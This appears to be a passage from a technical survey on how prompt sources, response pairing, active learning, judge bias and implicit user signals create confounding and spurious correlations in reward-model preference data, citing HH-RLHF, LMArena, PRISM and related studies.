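Some datasets rely on volunteers. Visitors to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site for comparing chatbots, type whatever they like, read two models' answers and vote for one. Their prompts cover what these visitors want to try out and leave out everyone who would never visit such a site. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes its prompts from Reddit and uses the top comments as responses. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the dataset treats one comment as preferred to another only if it received more votes without having been visible for longer, because older comments have had more time to collect votes. Reddit leaves out questions that people would ask a chatbot but not a crowd of strangers. Most of the votes also come from people who didn't ask the question.

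Paid writers follow instructions, so their prompts leave out whatever the instructions don't mention. The instructions for PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets about values, asked participants to start "values-guided" conversations, and PRISM's encouraged contentious topics such as abortion and religion. Neither dataset offers much evidence about everyday office tasks. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found that one response had more structured formatting than the other in 71% of LMArena comparisons but only 20% of PRISM's, probably because their topics differ.

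In the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, adversarial writers tried to make a model misbehave with their prompts. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, so the less harmful one counts as the winner. In the helpfulness half, they picked the more helpful response. *Balancing Enhancement, Harmlessness, and General Capabilities* (2024) notes that the helpfulness conversations therefore tended towards better outcomes and the harmlessness conversations towards worse ones. The prompt for a later comparison includes the conversation so far, so the writer's aim keeps shaping the prompts after the first message.

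The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF contains few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the dataset, says that the labels show a model what to avoid but not what to do instead. Some of the team's early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

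Prompts taken from logs of real chatbot use, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, are closer to ordinary requests. The rater is no longer the person who wrote the prompt, so the writer's aim can't affect the label directly, but the rater has to guess what the writer wanted. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts disagreements between raters by cause and finds an underspecified task in 20% of them in one dataset and 22% in another. One such prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a database server, with little detail about how.

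Finally, a language model can write the prompts. *RMGAP* (2026), a test for reward models, starts with four responses in different styles. For each one, a model writes a realistic prompt that favours it without naming the style. The same response can then be preferred under one prompt and rejected under another. The instructions require enough detail to create a strong preference, so the test excludes vague requests, which are common in real use.

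Prompts also matter when developers train the policy. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, discarded HH-RLHF's labels but used 75,815 of its prompts, with an existing reward model scoring the new responses. It left out prompts from HelpSteer3 and prompts with complex constraints because the reward model couldn't score them reliably. This is sensible, but it means the policy trains mainly on requests that the reward model already handles well.

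### When the person who asks also judges

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example of confounding by the prompt writer. Medical experts ask about niche topics, which leads models to use more jargon. Experts also like jargon more than other people do. Expertise therefore affects both the responses a person sees and the label they give.

Write $c$ for whatever the writer brings to the conversation, such as an aim or a profession. If the responses depend on the writer only through the prompt, then

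$$P(\ell\mid x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_c P(\ell\mid x,y_1,y_2,c)\,P(c\mid x)$$

The weights $P(c\mid x)$ describe the people who chose to write prompt $x$. If a team instead assigned prompts to raters at random, the weights would be $P(c)$, the same for every prompt.

Suppose people compare answers to questions they wrote themselves. Experts choose the answer with more jargon 80% of the time and non-experts 30% of the time, whatever the question. If experts write 90% of the niche questions and 10% of the everyday ones, the answer with more jargon wins $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.3=75\%$ of comparisons on niche questions and 35% on everyday ones. If there were equal numbers of niche and everyday questions, and they were assigned to the same raters at random, it would win 55% on each. The reward model learns to favor jargon on niche questions, although no rater's preference for jargon depends on the question.

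This does no harm if the same people keep asking the same questions. The 75% is the right prediction for the typical person who asks a niche question, but not for a newly diagnosed patient who asks about a rare disease and would choose the plainer answer 70% of the time.

### The HH-RLHF case study

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this kind of confounding on HH-RLHF, where raters judged each type of prompt with only one aim. Nobody had labelled the helpfulness half for harmlessness or the harmlessness half for helpfulness, so the experiment used synthetic labels for these two combinations from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

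Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could then vary the match rate, the share of comparisons in which the aim matches the type of prompt. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with match rates from 0.5 to 1.0 and equal numbers of comparisons for each aim. The prompt type is unrelated to the aim at a match rate of 0.5 and always matches it at 1.0, as in the original dataset. Every model received the aim as an input but not the prompt type, and used fixed text representations, as in the UltraFeedback experiment.

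They compared three architectures:

- **Base** adds the aim to the text representation and passes both through a single network.
- **Multihead** computes a shared representation of the text without using the aim, then passes it to one of two output networks, one for each aim.
- **Adversarial** adds to Multihead a network that tries to guess the aim from the shared representation. Training adjusts the representation to make this guess fail, which should remove information about the prompt type while keeping what matters for the reward.

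The table gives each model's accuracy on new comparisons. In mismatched cases, the aim differs from the one that originally went with the prompt.

| Match rate in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
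| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

When aim and prompt type coincide completely, all three models score below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%, and the more elaborate architectures no longer help. This makes sense because the output network for helpfulness was never trained on prompts that try to elicit harm, and nothing in the data shows how it should score them. This is the failure of overlap described in the previous section.

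An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem. If the test data had the same match rate as the training data, Multihead would score about 64% at a match rate of 0.5 and 68% at 1.0. A developer who chose between the two datasets by these scores would pick the one with complete confounding.

Making just one in five comparisons mismatched gives the Adversarial model about three quarters of the improvement it gets from full randomisation, bringing it to 61.3% on mismatched cases. The same data gives the Base model only about a third of its full-randomisation improvement.

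The experiment's original labels came from people and the crossed ones did not, which may explain why mismatched cases are harder even at a match rate of 0.5. Raising the match rate also removes mismatched examples, from 15,000 down to none, so part of the decline may come from having fewer relevant examples rather than from a misleading correlation. One could check this by keeping 3,000 mismatched comparisons and varying only the number of matched ones. If adding matched comparisons lowered accuracy on mismatched cases, the correlation would be the cause. Every model also received the rater's aim, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when nobody recorded it, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge is usually the case.

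An experiment with human labels supports the same conclusion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model only on the harmlessness half and tested it on the helpfulness half. It agreed with the raters 49.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on helpfulness. The two halves differ in both their prompts and the raters' aim, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

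### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Movva and colleagues compared seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They automatically extracted features of the responses and estimated how much each one changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect they found in that dataset. On HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points.

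The strongest examples on LMArena were cases where one model refused a sexual or otherwise toxic request and the other fulfilled it. The effect carries over to reward models. One trained on LMArena's labels chose correctly on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test where random guessing would score 25%.

However, the two results don't show that the two groups disagree about refusals. LMArena's users were judging whether they got what they had asked for. The crowdworkers in HH-RLHF's harmlessness half had instructions to find harm, which they could follow regardless of what they wanted from a chatbot for their own use.

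Movva and colleagues also used a language model to look for the same features in 10,000 comparisons from each dataset. Flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's users strongly favour an informal tone, while on PRISM informality lowers a response's chance of winning more than any other feature examined. A critical tone that stresses negative consequences makes a response more likely to win on Reddit and less likely to win on Community Alignment.

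LMArena's users, who judge answers to their own questions, favour jokes, as Reddit's voters do. Most Reddit voters didn't ask the question, so a joke can win there without helping anyone, but this probably doesn't fully explain why jokes do well.

Findeis and colleagues found similar contrasts using a different method, in which a language model checks each pair for 40 traits from a fixed list. When their agreement statistic is converted into win rates, the more casual response wins 60% of the time on LMArena and 35% on PRISM. The response that refuses more wins about 13% of the time on LMArena, 34% on PRISM and 59% on MultiPref, which has both expert and non-expert raters. Some of the most striking contrasts rest on very few cases. The more offensive response wins 87% of the time on LMArena, but only 70 of the 10,000 comparisons differed in this way. Findeis and colleagues add that these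 are correlations, so raters may not have meant to reward the traits themselves.

### Why sustainability loses in Community Alignment

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability lose 34 points of win rate. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The penalty probably doesn't reflect hostility to environmentalism, since three quarters of the raters identify as centrist or left-leaning.

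In one example, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. The losing response starts by insisting that sustainability should come first, then suggests renting clothes or buying them second-hand. In another, a beginner wants help building a website and gets advice about hosts that run on renewable energy. The team's method of generating responses probably contributed, because they told one model to write four answers with diverse values, so environmental advice appeared whether or not the question called for it.

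As with length in summaries and creative writing, the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose mentioning sustainability adds 20 points when it is relevant and subtracts 40 when it isn't. If it is relevant to one prompt in ten, the average effect is $0.1\times20-0.9\times40=-34$. If it were relevant to eight in ten, the average from the same raters would be $+8$. A reward model that learned only the first average would give lower scores to environmental advice even when someone asked how to cut their household's emissions.

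The association is spurious in the sense used here because it arises through quality. Irrelevant advice makes an answer worse, whatever the advice is about. However, Movva and colleagues inferred this from examples and did not measure the effect separately for prompts where sustainability was relevant. If sustainability advice still led to a 34-point drop on those prompts, their explanation would be wrong.

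### Do the users simply have different tastes?

The contrasts between datasets may also reflect real differences between people. LMArena's visitors might like jokes more than PRISM's participants do, whatever the prompt. *Diverging Preferences* supports this view, since its raters disagreed about the same pairs of responses, and it attributes the disagreement to opposing preferences rather than noise.

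Movva and colleagues found that the effect of mentioning sustainability differs significantly by country and by political views. The effect is also among those that vary most between individuals. If individual effects follow a normal distribution with the average and spread that they report, about one rater in ten favours responses that mention sustainability. However, Community Alignment's raters started their own conversations, so people with different politics may have asked different questions, and part of the political difference could come from the prompts.

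To tell the two explanations apart, a team would need to show the same prompts and responses to both groups. Casual responses win 60% of the time on LMArena and 35% on PRISM. If PRISM's raters judged LMArena's comparisons and chose the casual response 60% of the time, the prompts and responses would explain the difference. A rate of 35% would mean that the raters explain it, and a rate in between would mean that both matter. The team should also have LMArena's users judge PRISM's comparisons, and give everyone the same instructions. It should reuse the original response pairs because the datasets also drew on different models.

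Existing datasets provide parts of this design. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators labelled the same questions and answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This separates the aim from the type of prompt with human labels, whereas the HH-RLHF case study had to use synthetic ones. *RMGAP* keeps the responses fixed and varies the prompt, although a language model wrote the prompts. Neither dataset compares LMArena users with PRISM participants.

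On current evidence, the instructions in HH-RLHF explain at least part of the contrast over refusals, and irrelevance better explains most of the sustainability effect. For jokes and informality, differences in taste are still as plausible an explanation as differences in prompts.

### What happens when developers mix datasets?

Developers often train one reward model on several datasets. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, including the rater's aim. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its chance of beating another response, averaged over all alternatives and hidden contexts. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model and comparisons that cover all pairs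 equally.

The Borda count depends on how often people prefer something, and only loosely on how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to leave it out, even though the information helps the few who need it far more than it inconveniences everyone else. Similarly, when datasets are mixed, the number of comparisons from each source influences the outcome.

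One experiment on HH-RLHF measured the effect of mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data, using jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on helpfulness data alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. Training on harmlessness data alone reduced this to 3.7%, and training on both gave 25.1%. The combined model judged helpfulness correctly 68.2% of the time, 4.4 percentage points below the helpfulness-only model.

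Mixing datasets can also teach a reward model to recognise where a prompt came from. Suppose refusals win 35% of the relevant comparisons in LMArena and 57% in HH-RLHF, which is roughly what the gaps in those datasets imply. If the prompts look alike and each dataset supplies half of these comparisons, the model learns a win rate of 46%, close to indifference. But LMArena's users and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers probably phrase their requests differently. A flexible model could then learn both preferences and apply one or the other depending on the phrasing, so it would favour refusing a dangerous request in one wording and answering the same request in another.

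## What follows from the choice of responses to compare and comparisons to label?

After collecting prompts, a team generates responses, pairs them and decides which pairs to label. It usually does this before any labelling, so the selection term is zero. These choices can still leave a reward model unable to distinguish quality from length, because they determine how the two responses in a comparison differ.

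### How the responses differ

PRISM and Community Alignment asked participants for the same kind of conversation but generated the responses differently. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM sent each participant's opening prompt to up to four of 21 models and told the models to answer in under 50 words. The models sampled at high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses at once and instructed it to represent diverse values.

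Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. When asked about abortion, for example, one model gives information and another declines. Community Alignment's responses share a style but differ in content. One might recommend luxury options and another budget ones, or one might give practical steps and another advice about mindset. PRISM's labels can therefore show how much people dislike refusals, while Community Alignment's are better for showing which advice people prefer.

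In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how little independent samples vary in content. They gave everyday prompts to 21 recent models and classified the answers on two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Asking for four diverse responses at once raised these figures to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither value. Raising the temperature did not reliably help.

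With independent sampling, only about 150 prompts in 1,000 would let a rater choose a traditional answer, which many people might want. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferred values varied widely, and that the models' English answers matched only 41% of those preferences. Standard training methods learned all four values better from one model's deliberately varied responses than from PRISM's original responses by 21 models.

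Asking a model for diverse responses can also create spurious correlations. It probably put irrelevant environmental advice into the Community Alignment dataset. A model asked for a traditional answer may also write more formally than intended, and the labels would then not show whether annotators were responding to the traditional values or the formal style.

Drawing responses from many models creates a different problem, because the model's identity is a confounder if stronger models write both better and longer answers. Suppose models vary in strength with variance 1, and a response's quality and length each equal its model's strength plus independent noise of variance 1. When both responses come from one model, its strength cancels, so the gap in quality between them is uncorrelated with the gap in length. When they come from different models, each gap has variance 4 and their covariance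 is 2, so the correlation is 0.5. For the earlier reward model that measured quality with noise of variance 0.5, this correlation is enough to give length a weight of 0.2. HelpSteer3-Preference always compared responses from two different models.

PRISM contains both kinds of comparison. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) explains that after the opening turn, participants continued with the model they had rated highest and compared two of its responses. This removes confounding by model identity, but each participant's tastes now affect which responses they see. People who dislike refusals will tend to continue with a model that seldom refuses, so the people who mind refusals least will judge most of the later refusals. The 50-word limit kept length from influencing the ratings much, but it also makes PRISM of little use for studying whether people like long answers.

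### When the text gives away the answer

Some teams produce the worse response on purpose. In POVID, a dataset of questions about images, each rejected response is a standard answer with false details inserted. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on POVID and two similar datasets, then repeated the training and testing without the images.

| Dataset | Accuracy with images | Accuracy with text only |
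|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |

In POVID, the editing step inserted false details that were often descriptions the question hadn't asked for. A reward model could therefore pick the winner by penalising unrequested description, without seeing the image needed to check it. Even a model that saw the images scored as low as 47.8% when trained on POVID and tested on another dataset, slightly worse than guessing.

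Checking for length would not have revealed this. The preferred response was the longer one in only 31.5% of POVID's comparisons, and when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models lost little accuracy. In the other two datasets, high text-only accuracy is weaker evidence of a spurious correlation, because a reader can often recognise an irrelevant or implausible answer without the image. But the text-only models did much worse on data from other sources, so some of what they had learned was probably specific to each dataset.

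### Pairing the best response with the worst

A common way to get clear winners is to generate many responses, score them with an existing reward model, and keep the highest and lowest. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on sampling efficiently from language models, uses a typical version of this method. It samples 16 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, uses the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the winner and loser for DPO, and drops a prompt only if all 16 scores are identical.

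Suppose a prompt has four responses, one for each combination of good or bad and long or short. The scorer gives one point for quality and half a point for length, so the scores are 1.5 for good and long, 1 for good and short, 0.5 for bad and long, and 0 for bad and short. The rule always pairs the good, long response with the bad, short one, so 1,000 such prompts would produce essentially the same comparison 1,000 times.

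Drawing pairs at random gives six kinds of comparison:

| Higher score | Lower score | Quality gap | Length gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, long | Good, short | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good, long | Bad, long | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Good, long | Bad, short | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good, short | Bad, long | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Good, short | Bad, short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, long | Bad, short | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both gaps but not their product. If the order is random, each gap averages zero, and since the products add up to zero, the gaps are uncorrelated. Under best-against-worst pairing, their correlation is 1.

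Best-against-worst labels therefore depend only on the sum of the two weights. Gradient descent starting from zero weights would split that sum evenly, so the new reward model would give length as much weight as quality, twice the relative weight that the scorer gave it. Hiring people to relabel the pairs wouldn't help, because raters who cared only about quality would pick the same winner as the scorer in every pair.

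In this example the size of the length bonus makes no difference. A hundredth of a point would select the same pair, whereas with no bonus at all, and ties broken at random, the gaps would be uncorrelated again. Real scores are continuous, which makes the effect more gradual. Let quality and length be independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let the score be quality plus $a$ times length. For the best and worst of $N$ responses, shown in random order, the covariance of the gaps is

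$$\frac{a}{1+a^2}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R_N^2]-2\big)$$

where $R_N$ is the range (largest minus smallest) of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With two responses $\mathbb{E}[R_N^2]$ is exactly 2, so there is no covariance. The correlation grows with the number of candidates:

| Responses per prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation if $a=0.5$ | 0 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
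| Correlation if $a=0.1$ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what reward such data teach. The cleanest case pairs the best of $N$ responses with a loser drawn separately from the same model. If no single response is common, the learned reward is approximately

$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

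where $F(y)$ is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than $y$. This preserves the scorer's ranking, but the distances between responses depend on $N$. The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59 if $N=2$, 1.76 if $N=4$ and 8.8 if $N=16$, although nobody's preferences have changed. The gap also depends on which model wrote the responses, since that determines the percentiles.

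When winner and loser come from the same batch, as they do in practice, the higher-scoring response always wins, so the Bradley–Terry model generally doesn't fit. Training can keep lowering the loss by widening the reward gaps until it reaches a limit on the size of the rewards. Pukdee and colleagues show that the learned gaps approach those of the cleaner case as $N$ grows. Best-against-worst comparisons also concentrate on a single pair, the best possible response and the worst, so few comparisons involve responses of intermediate quality.

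In the simulations, the loss of variety eventually outweighed the benefit of clearer winners. With 131,072 comparisons, training on the best of two beat training on the best of eight by up to 10 percentage points. This reversal did not appear with real language-model responses to UltraFeedback prompts, where more candidates helped when comparisons were scarce and made little difference when they were plentiful. However, the reward model that chose the training pairs also labelled the test set. If it favoured length, a new model that learned the same bias would have scored well, so the experiment can't show whether the pairing rule caused such a bias.

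*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the rule. It generated 200 responses per prompt and tried different winners and losers for DPO. Training worked best when the loser scored two standard deviations below the mean, rather than lowest of all. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this choice gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points above the usual way of building pairs. The result doesn't show that spurious correlations are the cause, because very bad responses may just provide little useful training signal.

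### Choosing which comparisons to label

A team that can generate more pairs than it can label may use its current reward model to choose among them, a practice called active learning. The simplest version, uncertainty sampling, picks the comparisons whose predicted win probability is closest to 50%.

Optimal design instead looks for a set of comparisons that would pin down the reward model's weights. Let $x$ be the list of feature gaps in a comparison and $p$ the predicted chance that the first response wins. One label contributes the information

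$$p(1-p)\,x x^{\top}$$

and a D-optimal design chooses the set whose total information has the largest determinant, which makes the joint uncertainty about all the weights as small as possible. Take 100 comparisons of good-and-long with bad-and-short, and set every $p$ to one half. The total is $\begin{pmatrix}25&25\\25&25\end{pmatrix}$, whose determinant is zero. Replace half of them with good-and-short against bad-and-long and it becomes $\begin{pmatrix}25&0\\0&25\end{pmatrix}$, with a determinant of 625. The design seeks out the trade-off between quality and length that best-against-worst pairing never includes.

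Uncertainty sampling can also find the comparison between a good, short response and a bad, long one. A reward model that has learned equal weights for quality and length predicts 50% for that comparison, so uncertainty sampling gives it top priority for labeling. But the model also predicts 50% for two nearly identical responses, and labeling those reveals almost nothing because the label is random.

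The gain from choosing pairs can be large in principle. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They proved that for some distributions of passively collected comparisons, no reasonable number of labels is enough to estimate the weights, even if raters never make mistakes. But a learner that picks the pairs can estimate the weights efficiently, even from noisy labels. Their learner can request labels for any pair of feature values, which is harder to arrange with text.

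In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested active selection against spurious correlations in small grid worlds. In some, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful runs end at the goal with still water, so a reward model may learn to reward still water, and an agent trained on that reward can earn it by stopping anywhere.

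IMPEC picks the run whose place in a ranking would give the reward model the most information. It then inserts that run into a complete ranking of all the runs so far and derives a comparison with each of them. In one task with lava to avoid, agents trained this way earned an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning, mostly because the reward model learned the wrong goal less often.

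The evidence is suggestive at best, since each method was run only five times and the improvements were at most weakly significant. Choosing individual pairs by expected information, without the ranking, was often no better than the baseline, and in the simplest task its average was lower (7.3 against 12.9). The complete ranking may matter as much as the selection, because it supplies all the intermediate comparisons. However, it also relies on consistent labels, and the labels in these experiments had little noise.

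### When the reward model is wrong

Choosing comparisons by their features does no harm if the reward model has the right form and measures the features exactly. A good design then needs fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same weights.

Active learning is less safe when the reward model has the wrong form, because such a model fits a compromise across its comparisons, and active learning changes their mix. The earlier raters like length in stories and dislike it in summaries, by one unit of log-odds per unit of length in each case. Suppose the two responses in a comparison differ in length by 2 units for stories and 1 unit for summaries. A reward model with a single length weight learns about $+0.45$ from equal numbers of each. An optimal design for estimating that weight selects the largest length gaps, so it compares only stories, and the model learns $+1$. This estimate will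 look precise, but it is further from the summaries' true weight of $-1$ than the estimate from random sampling.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in simulations, one of which fits a straight line to data from a curve. For a line, the best design puts half of the observations at each end of the range, where they determine the slope most precisely but provide no evidence of the bend. If the curve is $y=x^2$ between 0 and 1, the line through the two ends has six times the average squared error of a line fitted to evenly spread points, and collecting more data at the ends does not reduce that error.

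They also simulated people choosing between a gamble and no change in their money. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory and the fitted model assumed it, adaptive selection reached the best available predictions faster than random selection. When the people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic account of choices under risk, the same model predicted worse with adaptive selection than with random selection. The bias tended to be larger the more wrong the model was. Assuming that choices were noisier than they really were reduced the bias but slowed learning.

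One remedy is to weight the chosen comparisons so that they represent the whole pool again. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights for choosing $M$ items one at a time, without replacement, from a pool of $N$. If the $m$th item had probability $q_m$ of being the next choice, its loss gets the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

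Random selection makes every weight 1. Suppose a team labels 100 comparisons from a pool of 1,000. If the first comparison it chose was five times as likely to be picked as under random selection, its weight is 0.28. If it was one fifth as likely, its weight is 4.6. These weights correct the mix of comparisons, but not labels that a later filter has distorted.

Every remaining item must have some chance of being selected at each step. Always choosing the most uncertain comparison breaks this condition, but a team can meet it by choosing a small share at random.

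In linear regression, the weights brought the fitted model close to the one that would have resulted from labeling the whole pool. In neural networks that classified images of digits and clothing, the weights removed the bias, but the trained networks were no better and often slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second, opposite bias. Active learning picks unusually hard items, which makes the measured loss too high. Overfitting makes it too low, because a flexible network fits its training items better than new ones. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only the first can leave a larger error.

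Reward models are large networks too, so the weights may not improve their training. But the experiments trained small image classifiers on few labels, and a language model fine-tuned on thousands of comparisons may overfit much less. The case for the weights is stronger when measuring a finished reward model's accuracy on actively chosen comparisons, because overfitting no longer offsets the bias from choosing them that way.

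### Selecting comparisons for a biased judge

Many teams save money by having a language model label most comparisons. The model's errors can cancel out on one mix of prompts but not on another. Suppose it overstates the longer response's chance of winning by 10 percentage points on creative prompts and understates it by 10 on factual ones. On an even mix, the average error is zero. If active learning picks four creative prompts for every factual one, the average error becomes $0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6$ points in favour of the longer response.

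Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, build this problem into the choice of comparisons. They model a person's log-odds as a weighted sum of features and the judge's as the same sum plus a second one for the judge's bias. A small set of human labels helps to separate the two. With one weight of each kind, the judge's labels carry this much usable information about the human weight:

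$$A - \frac{C^2}{D}$$

Here $A$ is the information the judge's labels would carry if the judge's bias were known, $D$ is the information about that bias, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. If the bias is a fixed bonus for length and we are trying to learn the human weight on length, then $A=C=D$ and the judge's labels contribute no information, however many there are. The method therefore prioritises comparisons in which human preference and judge bias would have different effects, especially where an error would change the policy's behaviour.

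Du and colleagues tested it on about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges, using 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels at a time. They measured policy regret, which is how far a policy based on the learned reward falls short of one based on a reference reward they had fitted to separate human data.

| How comparisons were chosen | Policy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
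|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Policy-weighted design, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Policy-weighted design, allowing for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Accounting for judge bias when choosing comparisons reduced regret by 29% relative to an otherwise identical design. Uncertainty sampling did worse than collecting no new labels, perhaps because it chose many comparisons between similar responses.

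On actual human choices, the best method beat random selection by only 0.05 percentage points, and all of the methods stayed below 59%. The regret figures also depend on the reference reward, which is itself an estimate. The method has to learn the judge's biases from past data, and in a simulation with little past data, the design that ignored judge bias did better.

### Labels that exist because a user acted

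In usage logs, users decide which responses receive a label. A person copies an answer, clicks on it or votes for it, and most people do nothing. The model of copying by Wang and colleagues, which treats the observed signal as preference times action, divides responses into four groups:

| | User disposed to act | User not disposed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the response | Copied | Not copied |
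| Didn't like it | Not copied | Not copied |

A copy identifies its group, but an uncopied response could belong to any of the other three. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates how likely each is. If $r$ is the probability that the user liked the response and $t$ the probability that the user was disposed to act, then

$$P(\text{liked}\mid\text{not copied}) = \frac{r(1-t)}{1-rt}$$

Suppose users like 70% of factual answers and 70% of conversational replies, and copy 80% of the factual answers they like but only 10% of the conversational replies they like. If they copy nothing they dislike, there is a 32% chance that a user liked an uncopied factual answer and a 68% chance that a user liked an uncopied conversational reply. ImplicitRM trains the reward model to treat uncopied factual answers as 32% liked and uncopied conversational replies as 68% liked. It updates its estimates of $r$ and $t$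 after each batch of data and recalculates these shares.

Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased if the shares are correct. The shares are hard to estimate because the chance of a copy depends only on the product $rt$. A response that 70% of users like and 10% are disposed to copy has the same copy rate, 7%, as one that 10% like and 70% are disposed to copy. If both $r$ and $t$ can be any function of the text, collecting more logs cannot distinguish these cases, and swapping the two estimates would not change the fit. Distinguishing them requires something more, such as a restriction on what $t$ may depend on or a sample of users who were asked directly.

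The method nevertheless did well on three datasets of explicit ratings. The table shows the share of variation in the true preferences that each reward model explained ($R^2$).

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating every uncopied response as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On average absolute error, some of the other methods beat ImplicitRM on the first two datasets. When Wang and colleagues either removed the possibility that users liked a response they didn't copy or froze the estimate of $t$, $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to between 0.65 and 0.68. Treating uncopied responses as disliked did the most damage when users copied few of the responses they liked. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over that approach was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the responses they liked,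 and 0.10 when they copied 90%.

Wang and colleagues simulated the copying in these experiments. They started from the ratings, gave each response a probability of being copied that depended on its true preference, and drew the copies at random. A harder test would make that probability depend on the kind of request, so that users liked factual and conversational answers equally but copied them at different rates. Every simulated copy also meant approval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real signals include mistakes such as misclicks, and people may also copy a bad answer to complain about it.

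A vote between two responses avoids part of this difficulty because it records a loser as well as a winner. But users choose whether to vote, and which response they prefer may affect that choice. Suppose users are evenly split between a refusal and an answer, but 30% of those who prefer the answer vote and only 10% of those who prefer the refusal do. The refusal then wins 25% of the recorded votes, a selection term of $-1.1$. It is unknown whether anything like this contributes to the strong dislike of refusals on LMArena. Someone would have to ask a random sample of non-voters which response they preferred, because neither the recorded votes nor the number of non-voters reveals this.

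## What does filtering after labelling do?

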